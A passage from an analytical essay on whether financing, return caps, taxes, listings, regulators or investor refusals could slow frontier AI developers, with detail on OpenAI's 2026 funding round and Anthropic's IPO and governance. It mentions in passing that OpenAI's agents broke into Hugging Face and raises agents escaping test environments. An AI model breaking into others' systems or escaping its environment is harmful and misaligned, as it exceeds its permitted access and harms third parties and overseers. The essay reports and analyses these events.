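| $120bn | 20% | 8.0% |

Founders of much smaller companies often sell 20% of their company in a single round. OpenAI's valuation would have to fall by more than 90% before it had to sell that large a share to raise $30 billion. A halved valuation on its own would therefore barely restrain the company.

Dilution adds up if a company needs to raise money every year. OpenAI was on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Raising that much every year for five years would dilute existing owners by about 15% if the company were worth $1.4 trillion before each round, and by about 27% if it were worth $700 billion. That would be a large loss, but most founders would accept it to keep competing.

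A lower price does more damage when it changes what other people do. Some investors buy mainly because they expect to sell at a higher price soon, and a falling price may drive them away. Lenders have less protection, because the company can raise less by selling shares if it gets into trouble. Suppliers may become nervous too. The financial publication IFR describes deals Altman has made in which suppliers raise much of the finance for OpenAI's computing capacity up front, so the suppliers' lenders also have to believe that OpenAI will pay. Researchers who lose faith in their shares can join a rival, though that may speed up the rival as much as it slows their old employer.

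### OpenAI's difficult autumn

In OpenAI's autumn 2026 round, the price fell and some investors withdrew, neither of which the company was used to. In August 2025, investors had wanted to buy five times as many shares as OpenAI was selling at a $300 billion valuation, and some early backers complained that they got too few, according to Fortune (2025). Doubts were growing by the following spring, when The Irish Times published *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) two weeks after the record $122 billion round closed.

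In September, investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, 2026). By late that month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October, OpenAI cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times reported on 30 October that OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026).

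Investors wired OpenAI about $11 billion on 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Six days later, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. On 1 December, *OpenAI investor doubts grow over valuation and cash needs* (Financial Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete the round. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit, according to a summary of that report, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). CNBC's higher total may therefore have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

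If $1.25 trillion was the pre-money valuation, as CNBC reported, OpenAI had sold less than 0.9% of itself. It could have offered a lower price but instead accepted a smaller round. Even at $852 billion, its valuation in March, raising the full $30 billion would have meant selling only 3.4% of the company, compared with 2.1% under the original plan. Perhaps few of the investors who stayed out would have bought at $852 billion either. But the managers may also have wanted to avoid a low price just before a listing planned for 2027. If so, their reluctance to lower the price restrained the company more than dilution would have.

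The investors' reasons were almost entirely commercial. They told the Financial Times that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was spending cash too fast, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, more than Anthropic had lost from operations in its entire history. In September, it told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Anthropic was competing for many of the same investors, and one who had backed both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. TechCentral.ie adds that some backers were annoyed that OpenAI presented its lower valuation as a benefit to them.

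Nobody in these accounts refused to invest because OpenAI's models were unsafe, although its agents had broken into Hugging Face only months before. Landymore lists fear of tighter regulation after the Democrats' midterm victory among the reasons for the wider fall in AI shares, and this is the closest the accounts come to a safety concern. The round therefore reflected market weakness rather than financial restraint.

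It also doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI by early December. Press accounts of the round mention no cut to research or compute, though a private company could make one without announcing it. On the day the $11 billion arrived, finance chief Sarah Friar said OpenAI would press ahead with its US data centres, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). But she was answering fears about the elections, not about the round.

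Published compute figures don't settle the question either. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and a July presentation raised this to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's December figure of about $750 billion is lower than July's, but it covers commitments and probably excludes some planned spending, so it doesn't show that OpenAI cut anything. Spending accelerated during the second half of the year. The projected $45 billion cash burn for 2026 was about 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026).

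At that rate, the $19 billion gap between the original target and the money received would pay for about five months. OpenAI also had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, though the Journal's report doesn't specify how much of that was cash. The shortfall could affect spending in 2027 or 2028 if investors stay away, but it was too small to force a quick change.

Difficulty finding ordinary investors may even have brought OpenAI more compute. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the round's largest backers, and Dina reports that their deal would include an option for OpenAI to lease new computing capacity in the region. A company that can't find enough ordinary investors may turn to investors who also want to supply it with compute.

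### Limits on returns

A limit on what investors can earn is a form of price control. They will pay less for a share if somebody else gets part of its future value. OpenAI used such a limit for six years. When it created a for-profit company under its nonprofit in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times the money they put in and said it expected lower caps for later ones. Any value above the cap would go to the nonprofit:

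investor's payout = the smaller of (value of the stake) and (cap × money invested)

The cap mainly affected the reward for extreme success. Suppose an investment has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the money and a 10% chance of returning ten times, and is otherwise worthless. Without a cap, its average return is 11 times the money:

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10 = 11

A cap of 100 times reduces this to 2:

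0.01 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 2

Investors still double their money on average, so they have good reason to invest. But extreme success now accounts for half of their average return instead of 91%, which gives them less reason to favour a reckless attempt at it over a safer route to ordinary success.

The cap didn't keep large investors away at first. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019 and agreed to invest billions more in 2023. But as the sums grew, investors such as SoftBank wanted conventional shares. Altman said in May 2025 that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but not when many strong companies were competing. That October, ordinary shares with no limit on investors' returns replaced the capped ones. The nonprofit received about 26% of the business and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

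Restoring the old cap of 100 times an investor's money would achieve nothing for new investors at current valuations. Someone who bought at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would reach the cap only if OpenAI became worth about $125 trillion, roughly a year's output of the whole world economy. A cap of three times would matter, because it would limit new investors' returns to about 25% a year over five years. But they could then buy uncapped shares in a rival, so the cap would have to cover every developer.

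A government could use tax to limit all developers. One forum proposal would reduce the profit motive by taxing the profits of companies that build AI, and perhaps those of businesses that use it, at possible rates from 20% to more than 80%. Some of the revenue would fund nonprofit safety research. By the proposal's estimate, there were about 400 safety researchers at the time, who would cost around $160 million a year. Another option in the proposal is to require companies to prove that a model is safe before they can use it commercially.

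The paper raises several objections. For-profit companies do much of the safety research, which might shrink with their budgets, and a few public grantmakers would have too much control over the rest. Developers in other countries would keep racing, and companies would move to avoid the tax. Slower adoption could make later advances arrive more suddenly. Even without profits, researchers would want the prestige of a breakthrough.

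The tax's effect on investment is also uncertain. OpenAI makes no profit, so it would pay nothing at first, but its valuation would fall as soon as investors expected the tax. An 80% tax on all future profits might reduce a $1.4 trillion valuation to about $280 billion, and a $30 billion investment would then buy 9.7% of the company. New investors would expect the same return as before because they would pay less for each share, and existing owners would bear the loss. The tax would slow development only if it made new data centres and training runs unprofitable. If companies could deduct the full cost of these immediately, and the government paid them 80% of any loss, every project that was profitable before the tax would still be profitable after it.

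### Who could lower valuations on purpose?

A developer's board could sell shares below the market price, but that would give new investors a bargain at existing shareholders' expense. A cautious fund could offer less, but in a popular round that would make no noticeable difference. In August 2025, OpenAI's round would still have filled if investors behind four-fifths of the demand had withdrawn.

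Central banks can lower the value of distant profits by raising interest rates. In the earlier example, investors who required 20% a year needed OpenAI to be worth $3.1 trillion in five years. If higher rates made them require 22%, they would pay about $1.15 trillion today instead of $1.25 trillion, only 8% less. To cause that drop, a central bank would have to make borrowing more expensive for every home buyer and business in the country.

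Officials can also warn that prices are too high, but there is little sign that investors listen. On 8 October 2025, the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that valuations of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched. The Nasdaq, an American index dominated by technology shares, closed at a record high the same day. It fell sharply two days later, but only after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026.

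Earlier warnings did not stop prices from rising either. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and the Nasdaq nearly quadrupled before it peaked in 2000. In July 2014, the Federal Reserve described the valuations of smaller biotechnology companies as stretched. Their shares dropped that day but rose by more than half over the following year. Prices might have risen even more without the warnings, but the warnings were not a reliable way to slow an industry down.

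New facts about a company have a more visible effect. After the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's flat revenue in December 2026, futures on the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.9%, a fund that tracks chip makers lost 4.7% in early trading and SoftBank's shares fell 7% in Tokyo. A law requiring large private developers to publish audited accounts would therefore probably move valuations more than another official warning, though not always down. Anthropic's listing documents showed quarterly revenue up 1,127% in a year, and accounts like those would help a developer raise money faster.

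## When a developer goes public

A developer that lists its shares has to publish accounts every three months, and in return it can raise money from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both prepared to list in 2026. OpenAI delayed its listing, and Sam Altman gave safety as a reason. Anthropic went ahead, raised more than $100 billion, and announced eleven days later that it had postponed training its next model. These two cases alone don't show whether keeping developers off the stock market would slow them down.

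### Why OpenAI waited

Both companies began in June with a confidential filing, which lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a draft before the public sees it. The filing doesn't commit a company to going public, and Anthropic (2026) said its own gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions. Fortune (2026) noted that companies can withdraw these filings without the public ever hearing about them, but it still saw the start of a race to list first.

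On 11 September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" with so much happening in AI safety, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). He wanted time to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate.

Safety probably wasn't the only reason, because OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. SpaceX's listing was a top consideration, according to a New York Times report from that month cited by Ma. SpaceX sold its shares at $135, and they rose above $200 before falling as low as about $108. The war with Iran was also unsettling markets and pushing up oil prices.

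OpenAI also didn't need to list right away. It had closed its $122 billion round in March, and by September it no longer needed a listing to get Amazon's conditional $35 billion, because Amazon had paid early. Altman said the company felt no pressure to list. OpenAI's willingness to wait therefore doesn't show that it would give up something it needed.

Weak markets don't fully explain the decision either. Anthropic listed in November, after the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But Anthropic was the more popular company by then, and OpenAI's trouble with its private round that autumn suggests public investors might have been cautious about it too.

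The safety incidents most likely strengthened a decision OpenAI already favoured for commercial reasons. The incidents were also a commercial problem. OpenAI would have had to describe the Hugging Face attack to investors, who could sue if the description misled them. California also sued the company over the attack in the week that Anthropic listed.

Altman also defended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, saying the company must be able to make decisions "that are not obviously in the interest of our business". That is a reason for a developer to stay private for as long as it may need to stop and fix its models. But the postponement affected only the date when OpenAI could sell shares to the public. It didn't limit training, and the company kept raising money privately.

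### What Anthropic raised

Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Demand was strong enough for it to sell more shares than planned, at $83 each. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price.

The money came from two sales, which Observer sets out in detail.

| Part of the sale | What changed hands | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in the IPO | 956.4 million shares | $79.4bn to Anthropic, before fees |
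| Existing shares in the IPO | 23.6 million shares | About $2bn to the sellers |
| Private placement | Shares for Google and Nvidia ($10bn each), AMD ($2.5bn), Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron ($1bn each) and TSMC ($0.5bn) | $26bn to Anthropic |

Anthropic expected to keep $104.8 billion after fees and expenses. It would have received some of this anyway, because Google and AMD were partly fulfilling earlier promises.

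The new shares from both sales came to about 9.6% of the company at its $1.1 trillion valuation, or 7% at the $1.5 trillion valuation that includes employees' options and restricted stock.

Observer and WGCU call Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. But Ma puts SpaceX's total at $85 billion, which would make SpaceX's IPO larger. The higher figure may include extra shares that the banks managing the sale had an option to buy.

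Going public can be an expensive way to raise money when the shares jump on the first day. If Anthropic had sold its new shares at the first-day closing price, it would have received about $13.6 billion more, a larger sum than OpenAI's investors wired on 6 November. But Anthropic probably couldn't have sold so many shares at that price.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also told investors that people could lose control of AI.

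Such warnings don't commit Anthropic to anything. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, because investors can't easily claim they were misled about a danger the prospectus described. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the full filing in his newsletter thezvi, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

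Anthropic's statements to investors about acting alone are more informative, because its lawyers would have wanted investors to know if it had planned a long slowdown on its own. As Mowshowitz reads them, Anthropic will voluntarily give outside evaluators permanent access, but will do the rest of what Amodei calls pacing the frontier only if the whole industry does. In a June blog post, Anthropic likewise said a slowdown might benefit the world, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)).

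The same filing presents automated AI research as central to the business. Mowshowitz describes the core plan as "closing the loop", or using Claude to build better versions of Claude, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. People who bought the shares were therefore investing in the kind of progress that Amodei wants to limit.

In an amended version of the filing, Anthropic added that it might soon reach its own internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It had not found that any of its current models crossed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. It admitted that it hadn't always noticed sharp accelerations promptly and might miss one in future. It also said that AI could speed up development faster than the company could build and test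 safeguards.

Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. To keep people in control, it is considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. But saying so doesn't commit it to making those changes, and a shareholder couldn't use the statement to force the company to do anything.

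Amodei sounded firmer at the ceremony that opened trading. He promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and would not give in to business or political pressure. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did. He also argued that the new money would strengthen the company's resolve, which is the opposite of the idea behind financial restraint. Having more money does make it easier for a company to wait, but it also lets the company pay for a bigger training run.

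### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The stated purpose of the delay was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them can run it.

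Amodei said that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to alignment projects. That is about 2% of its staff of roughly 5,300, but probably a much larger share of the people who train frontier models. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

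The company did decide to slow down alone, which went further than the prospectus had led investors to expect, but the slowdown was small. During the delay, the company can still use its chips for experiments or customers. The delayed model may also turn out more capable than one started in November. If effective compute grew at the full-speed rate in the worked example, a factor of 10.5 a year, a run of the same length that began six weeks later could use about 30% more of it.

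The two-week wait could matter more if AI systems come to do most of the research. A company that produced an improved model every month would lose about half the time it could use each one for research, compared with 4% if it produced one a year.

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's new money neither caused nor prevented the delay. But the timing shows that a listed developer can postpone a major training run within two weeks of its IPO. A delay after a disappointing quarter would be a better test, because it would be more expensive.

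### Who controls Anthropic

Ordinary shareholders would have difficulty forcing Anthropic to train faster because the company divided its voting rights among several classes of shares (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

| Holder | Class of share | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors | A | One vote per share on general matters |
| The seven founders | F, a single share | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
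| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| Mainly business partners | N | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to vote their single share. If the company issues a billion new ordinary shares, that share will still carry 50.1% of the vote. The founders also own ordinary shares, so outside investors hold less than the remaining 49.9% of the vote. These arrangements could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

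The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic intends them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Because the trustees choose most of the board, they could in principle replace directors who ignored safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

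Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. The company warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). After that warning, a shareholder who lost money because of a safety delay would have a weak case against the company.

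Delaware lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a company's shares sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests. In a listed company, owning $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's May valuation, 2% was worth about $19 billion. After the first day of trading, about 20,600 shares would have been enough, so the listing gave many more people the right to sue. But courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. People harmed by AI can't sue under this rule unless they own enough shares.

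A shareholder could use the same right to argue that the board had neglected profit. So public benefit status permits Anthropic to slow down but doesn't require it to. The status also doesn't stop shareholders from selling, which would lower the share price and the value of employees' pay.

The share price also affects the founders' wealth. Rai lists their holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. That is roughly 13% of the shares outstanding, or about $20 billion for each founder at the IPO price. A 10% fall in the price would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they stand to gain personally, but they may still care how much they can give away.

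Founder control therefore means that outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, whether they want to stop a training run or train a dangerous model. In the second case, people would have to rely on the trust, the board or a government to stop them. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make replacing the board slower.

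### Whether listing speeds a developer up

A listed company reports its results every quarter, and its managers may sacrifice long-term work to meet expectations. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed more than 400 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Safety research is an obvious target for such cuts because it rarely brings in revenue within three months.

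Expectations for Anthropic are already extreme. Mowshowitz wrote that 45% revenue growth over three months "was not good growth", and partly blamed models that users disliked. Even as a private company, OpenAI faces the same pressure to release models early, but private investors don't reprice it every few seconds as the stock market would.

Listing also makes later fundraising quicker. At Anthropic's first closing price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, so it could raise another $30 billion by selling about 2.3% of the company. Such a sale can often be completed within days, whereas OpenAI spent much of the autumn negotiating for a smaller sum. A listed developer can also pay for acquisitions with its own shares.

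But going public could also discourage managers from hiding serious safety problems, because they would have to worry about shareholder lawsuits as well as regulators. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company and its directors over a materially misleading prospectus without having to prove intent to deceive. The company's quarterly reports carry legal risks too.

But securities law protects investors from misleading information, not the public from AI. A listed company must usually disclose a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. That rule doesn't clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into someone else's systems. An incident can also be dangerous without being material to a company worth more than a trillion dollars. And if a company describes a danger accurately, securities law doesn't require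 it to stop the activity that causes it.

The best evidence on how listing affects research comes from Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). The paper compares innovative American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and then listed with those that withdrew and stayed private. Companies that withdraw may have worse prospects, so to separate the effect of listing from that difference, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq during the two months after each filing. A falling market makes some companies withdraw, and which companies have filed just before a fall is largely a matter of luck.

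Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have had they stayed private, but the quality of those patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by roughly 40%. Inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology. Bernstein concluded that going public changes how companies innovate, rather than simply reducing how much they innovate.

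His results suggest that a listing might make an AI developer less inventive, but they are weaker evidence that it would slow the developer down. AI companies don't patent many of their most important methods, and much of their progress comes from compute, which an IPO helps them buy. Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, perhaps to a rival. If the unusual, long-term research that suffers includes work on alignment, a listing could make models less safe without making them much less capable.

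Bernstein also found that innovation declined less when the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. Anthropic's founders are much harder to remove than most chief executives, so I expect a smaller effect at Anthropic.

His method also mainly measures the effect on companies that would withdraw a planned listing in a falling market. OpenAI, which hesitated after SpaceX's shares fell, looks more like those companies than Anthropic does, since Anthropic listed despite a falling market.

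Listing may instead help innovation at companies that need a lot of outside money. *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (Acharya and Xu, 2017) compared listed and private American companies. In industries that depend on external finance, listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private companies. In industries that could pay for research from their own income, listed companies had no significant advantage. Frontier AI depends on outside money more than almost any other industry, so the money from a listing probably matters more than the distraction for a developer short of cash, though the pressure may matter more for one that already has plenty.

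### Could a regulator delay a listing on safety grounds?

The SEC can delay an IPO only if the company's disclosure to investors is inadequate. It doesn't judge whether the business is good or safe. The first pages of Anthropic's filing include the standard statement that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares, and that anyone who claims otherwise commits a crime.

A company can't sell its shares until its registration statement takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. By law, the statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, but companies normally add a clause that postpones the date while SEC staff send questions and the company revises its answers. When the staff have finished, the company asks the SEC to let the statement take effect at a chosen time. Anthropic's first day of trading came about five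 and a half months after its confidential filing.

SEC staff could use this process to ask hard questions about AI safety, such as how often a developer's agents had escaped from test environments, or what would happen to revenue if the company had to withdraw its best model. Each round of questions could take weeks. But a company that answered fully would eventually satisfy the staff, even if its answers were alarming.

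The law tells the SEC to consider the public interest when deciding whether to let a statement take effect early. But if the SEC refused for safety reasons, the company could remove the postponing clause, and the statement would take effect automatically after 20 days. Navan, a travel software company, listed this way during the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, when most SEC staff were not at work. To block the sale for longer, the SEC would need a stop order, which requires it to show that the filing is incomplete or misleading. It would not have those grounds if a developer truthfully described its model as likely to cause a disaster.

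Some American states used to go further and judge whether an offering was fair to investors. When Apple went public in December 1980, Massachusetts barred the sale of its shares to residents because regulators considered them too risky at that price. Apple sold the shares elsewhere and raised about $100 million, so the ban didn't slow the company, and some Massachusetts investors missed a very profitable investment. In 1996, Congress took away the states' power to review offerings on the main national exchanges, so Massachusetts couldn't have blocked Anthropic's IPO in the same way, though states can still pursue fraud.

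Chinese authorities have much more control over the timing of listings. In November 2020, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had expected to raise at least $34 billion. China has also stopped all new listings several times, usually to support falling share prices.

In *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation* (2021), Cong and Howell studied companies that already had approval to list when one of those general suspensions delayed them. The companies' patenting fell during the delay and remained lower for years after they listed. Cong and Howell attribute much of this to uncertainty, since managers who don't know when money will arrive avoid starting long projects. A safety delay with no fixed end might therefore slow a developer more than the missing money alone would. It might also discourage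 the long projects that make AI safer.

Congress could give American regulators a similar power by requiring a safety certificate before a frontier developer's registration took effect. The requirement would have to cover large private rounds as well. Otherwise a developer could raise the money privately, as OpenAI did in March with a $122 billion round. Blocking only the IPO would also deprive the public of the audited accounts and risk disclosures that come with it.

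Even a certificate that covered both would be slow to affect a company with a lot of cash. Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year. If a regulator had postponed its IPO by six months, Anthropic could have kept training throughout.

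## Investors who refuse to fund

An investor who thinks a developer is moving too fast can decline to buy its shares without waiting for a regulator, but this slows the developer only if nobody else supplies the money. In most industries somebody else does. However, when banks that accounted for more than half of the coal industry's debt adopted policies against lending to it, many coal companies couldn't replace them.

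### The replacement problem

Suppose a developer wants to sell $20 billion of shares, and investors are willing to buy $60 billion worth at the asking price. Investors with $40 billion can walk away and the developer still gets everything it wanted. If investors with $45 billion refuse, it raises $15 billion:

money raised = the smaller of (round size) and (willing capital − refusals)

How many investors must refuse to shrink a round depends on how the money on offer is divided among them. If a company is raising $20 billion and sixty funds offer $1 billion each, 41 of them must refuse before the round shrinks. If three investors offer $15 billion each and smaller funds offer $15 billion in total, the same round shrinks by a quarter when those three refuse.

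Some real rounds are even more concentrated. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised 90% of OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, and OpenAI would have struggled to replace all three. But Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI, so they had more reason than most investors to invest.

The surplus of willing investors also varies over time. OpenAI had more investors than it needed in 2025 but not in the autumn of 2026, when each further refusal would have reduced its round by the full amount withheld. A cautious fund therefore has the most influence when other investors are already leaving for commercial reasons.

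A developer that runs out of its usual investors can seek money from others. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) puts the world's sovereign wealth funds at about $11 trillion, and hedge funds and private equity firms at about $5 trillion each. Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 was about 0.3% of the combined $21 trillion, although most of that money is invested elsewhere or subject to rules against such risky investments. Anthropic declined Saudi money in 2024, but in July 2025 Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to offer and thought that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

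Even a successful refusal might not stop the work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a laboratory that lost the market's confidence would more likely be bought than closed, although the pace of its development would change. If the buyer were Google or Microsoft, it could pay for training from its own profits, and the investors who had refused would have no further influence over the laboratory.

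### Selling shares barely changes the cost of capital

Most research on refusal concerns divestment, in which investors sell shares they already own. Like a tender offer, such a sale doesn't change how much money the company has.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, consider two ways that divestment might change a company. The new owners might push it to behave better, but this is unlikely, since the investors who cared about its behavior were the ones who sold. Alternatively, the share price might fall far enough to raise the company's cost of capital and make some of its projects unprofitable.

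Their formula calculates the rise in the cost of capital from the fraction of capital that refuses to hold the shares, the fraction of companies it avoids, and how closely the avoided companies' shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States, socially conscious funds hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Large portfolios of "clean" and "dirty" shares move almost together, so other investors need only a tiny extra return to swap one for the other. The formula therefore gives a rise of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point.

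A change of that size would barely affect OpenAI's valuation. If investors who required a return of 20% a year for five years required 20.0044% instead, a $1.25 trillion valuation would fall by about $230 million. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk gives a figure of 8 basis points, using a trade group's much more generous estimate of socially conscious investment. That would reduce the same valuation by about $4 billion.

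Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that socially responsible investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. The remaining investors have to hold everything the others refuse, and they demand a noticeably higher return only when the unwanted shares make up a large part of their savings. If 2% of capital leaves, each remaining investor has to hold only about 2% more of the unwanted shares. If half leaves, each has to hold twice as much, and if 80% leaves, five times as much.

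They also tested the prediction on companies that joined or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the largest social index fund tracks. Joining or leaving had little effect on a company's share price or cost of capital.

These results don't transfer perfectly to private AI developers. A fund that sells an oil company can find a clean portfolio that performs much the same, but there is no close substitute for a stake in OpenAI. The lack of a substitute should make refusal somewhat more powerful than the formula suggests, but it also gives each investor a stronger reason not to refuse.

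### Leaving compared with voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares leaving a company with staying and voting. In its theoretical model, a company can prevent some harm to the public by paying a fixed cost, and each investor gives other people's welfare some weight, which may be zero.

Suppose a company can prevent $3 billion of harm at a cost of $1 billion, and a shareholder owns a millionth of the company. Prevention costs her $1,000 and brings everyone else a net gain of $2 billion. She will vote for it if she gives other people's welfare at least one two-millionth of the weight she gives her own. If most shareholders care that much, the company will prevent the harm.

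Selling shares requires much more commitment from responsible investors than voting does. When they sell, the price falls and selfish investors buy, which undoes part of the effect. In the model, nobody sells unless the most responsible investors would be willing to bear most of the cost of prevention. Selling also sometimes pushes a company into prevention that costs more than the harm it prevents. It works better than voting only when the majority of shareholders are entirely selfish, since they would vote against any costly prevention.

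The case for voting is weaker in AI. The model assumes a binding vote by shareholders with small, diversified holdings, but a six-month delay at OpenAI could cost SoftBank billions of dollars. It also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is, but people disagree about this. At Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, founders hold about half of the votes or more, so outside shareholders can't win without them.

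An investor who has not yet bought shares has no vote, but she can demand terms, such as a safety tranche, as a condition of investing. If the developer needs her money, this gives her more influence than a shareholder who can only sell.

### When banks stopped lending to coal companies

Banks do supply new money, and their refusals have had larger effects. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studied banks that limited or ended their financing of coal. By 2021, 74 of the banks in its data had such a policy. Banks with these policies had previously provided 60% of the coal industry's debt.

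Coal was becoming less profitable in many countries, so a drop in lending after the policies could have happened because companies wanted fewer loans. To account for this, Green and Vallee looked at which banks each company had used before the policies existed. Two companies of similar size in the same country might have had different banks, one of which later adopted a strict policy. If the company with the strict bank then borrowed less than the other, weak demand for coal was unlikely to explain the difference.

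Companies with one standard deviation more exposure to the policies issued 20% less debt a year. Green and Vallee found no sign that these companies built new relationships with banks that had no policy or sold more shares to make up the difference. Small companies and mining companies lost the most.

The policies also affected what the companies did. In a sample of about 4,100 coal-fired power plants, those whose owners were one standard deviation more exposed to the policies were 41% more likely to close in any given year after 2015. Before 2015, when few banks had policies, exposure didn't predict closures. The 2024 draft estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of carbon emissions, but the abstract of the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers this to 0.62 gigatons.

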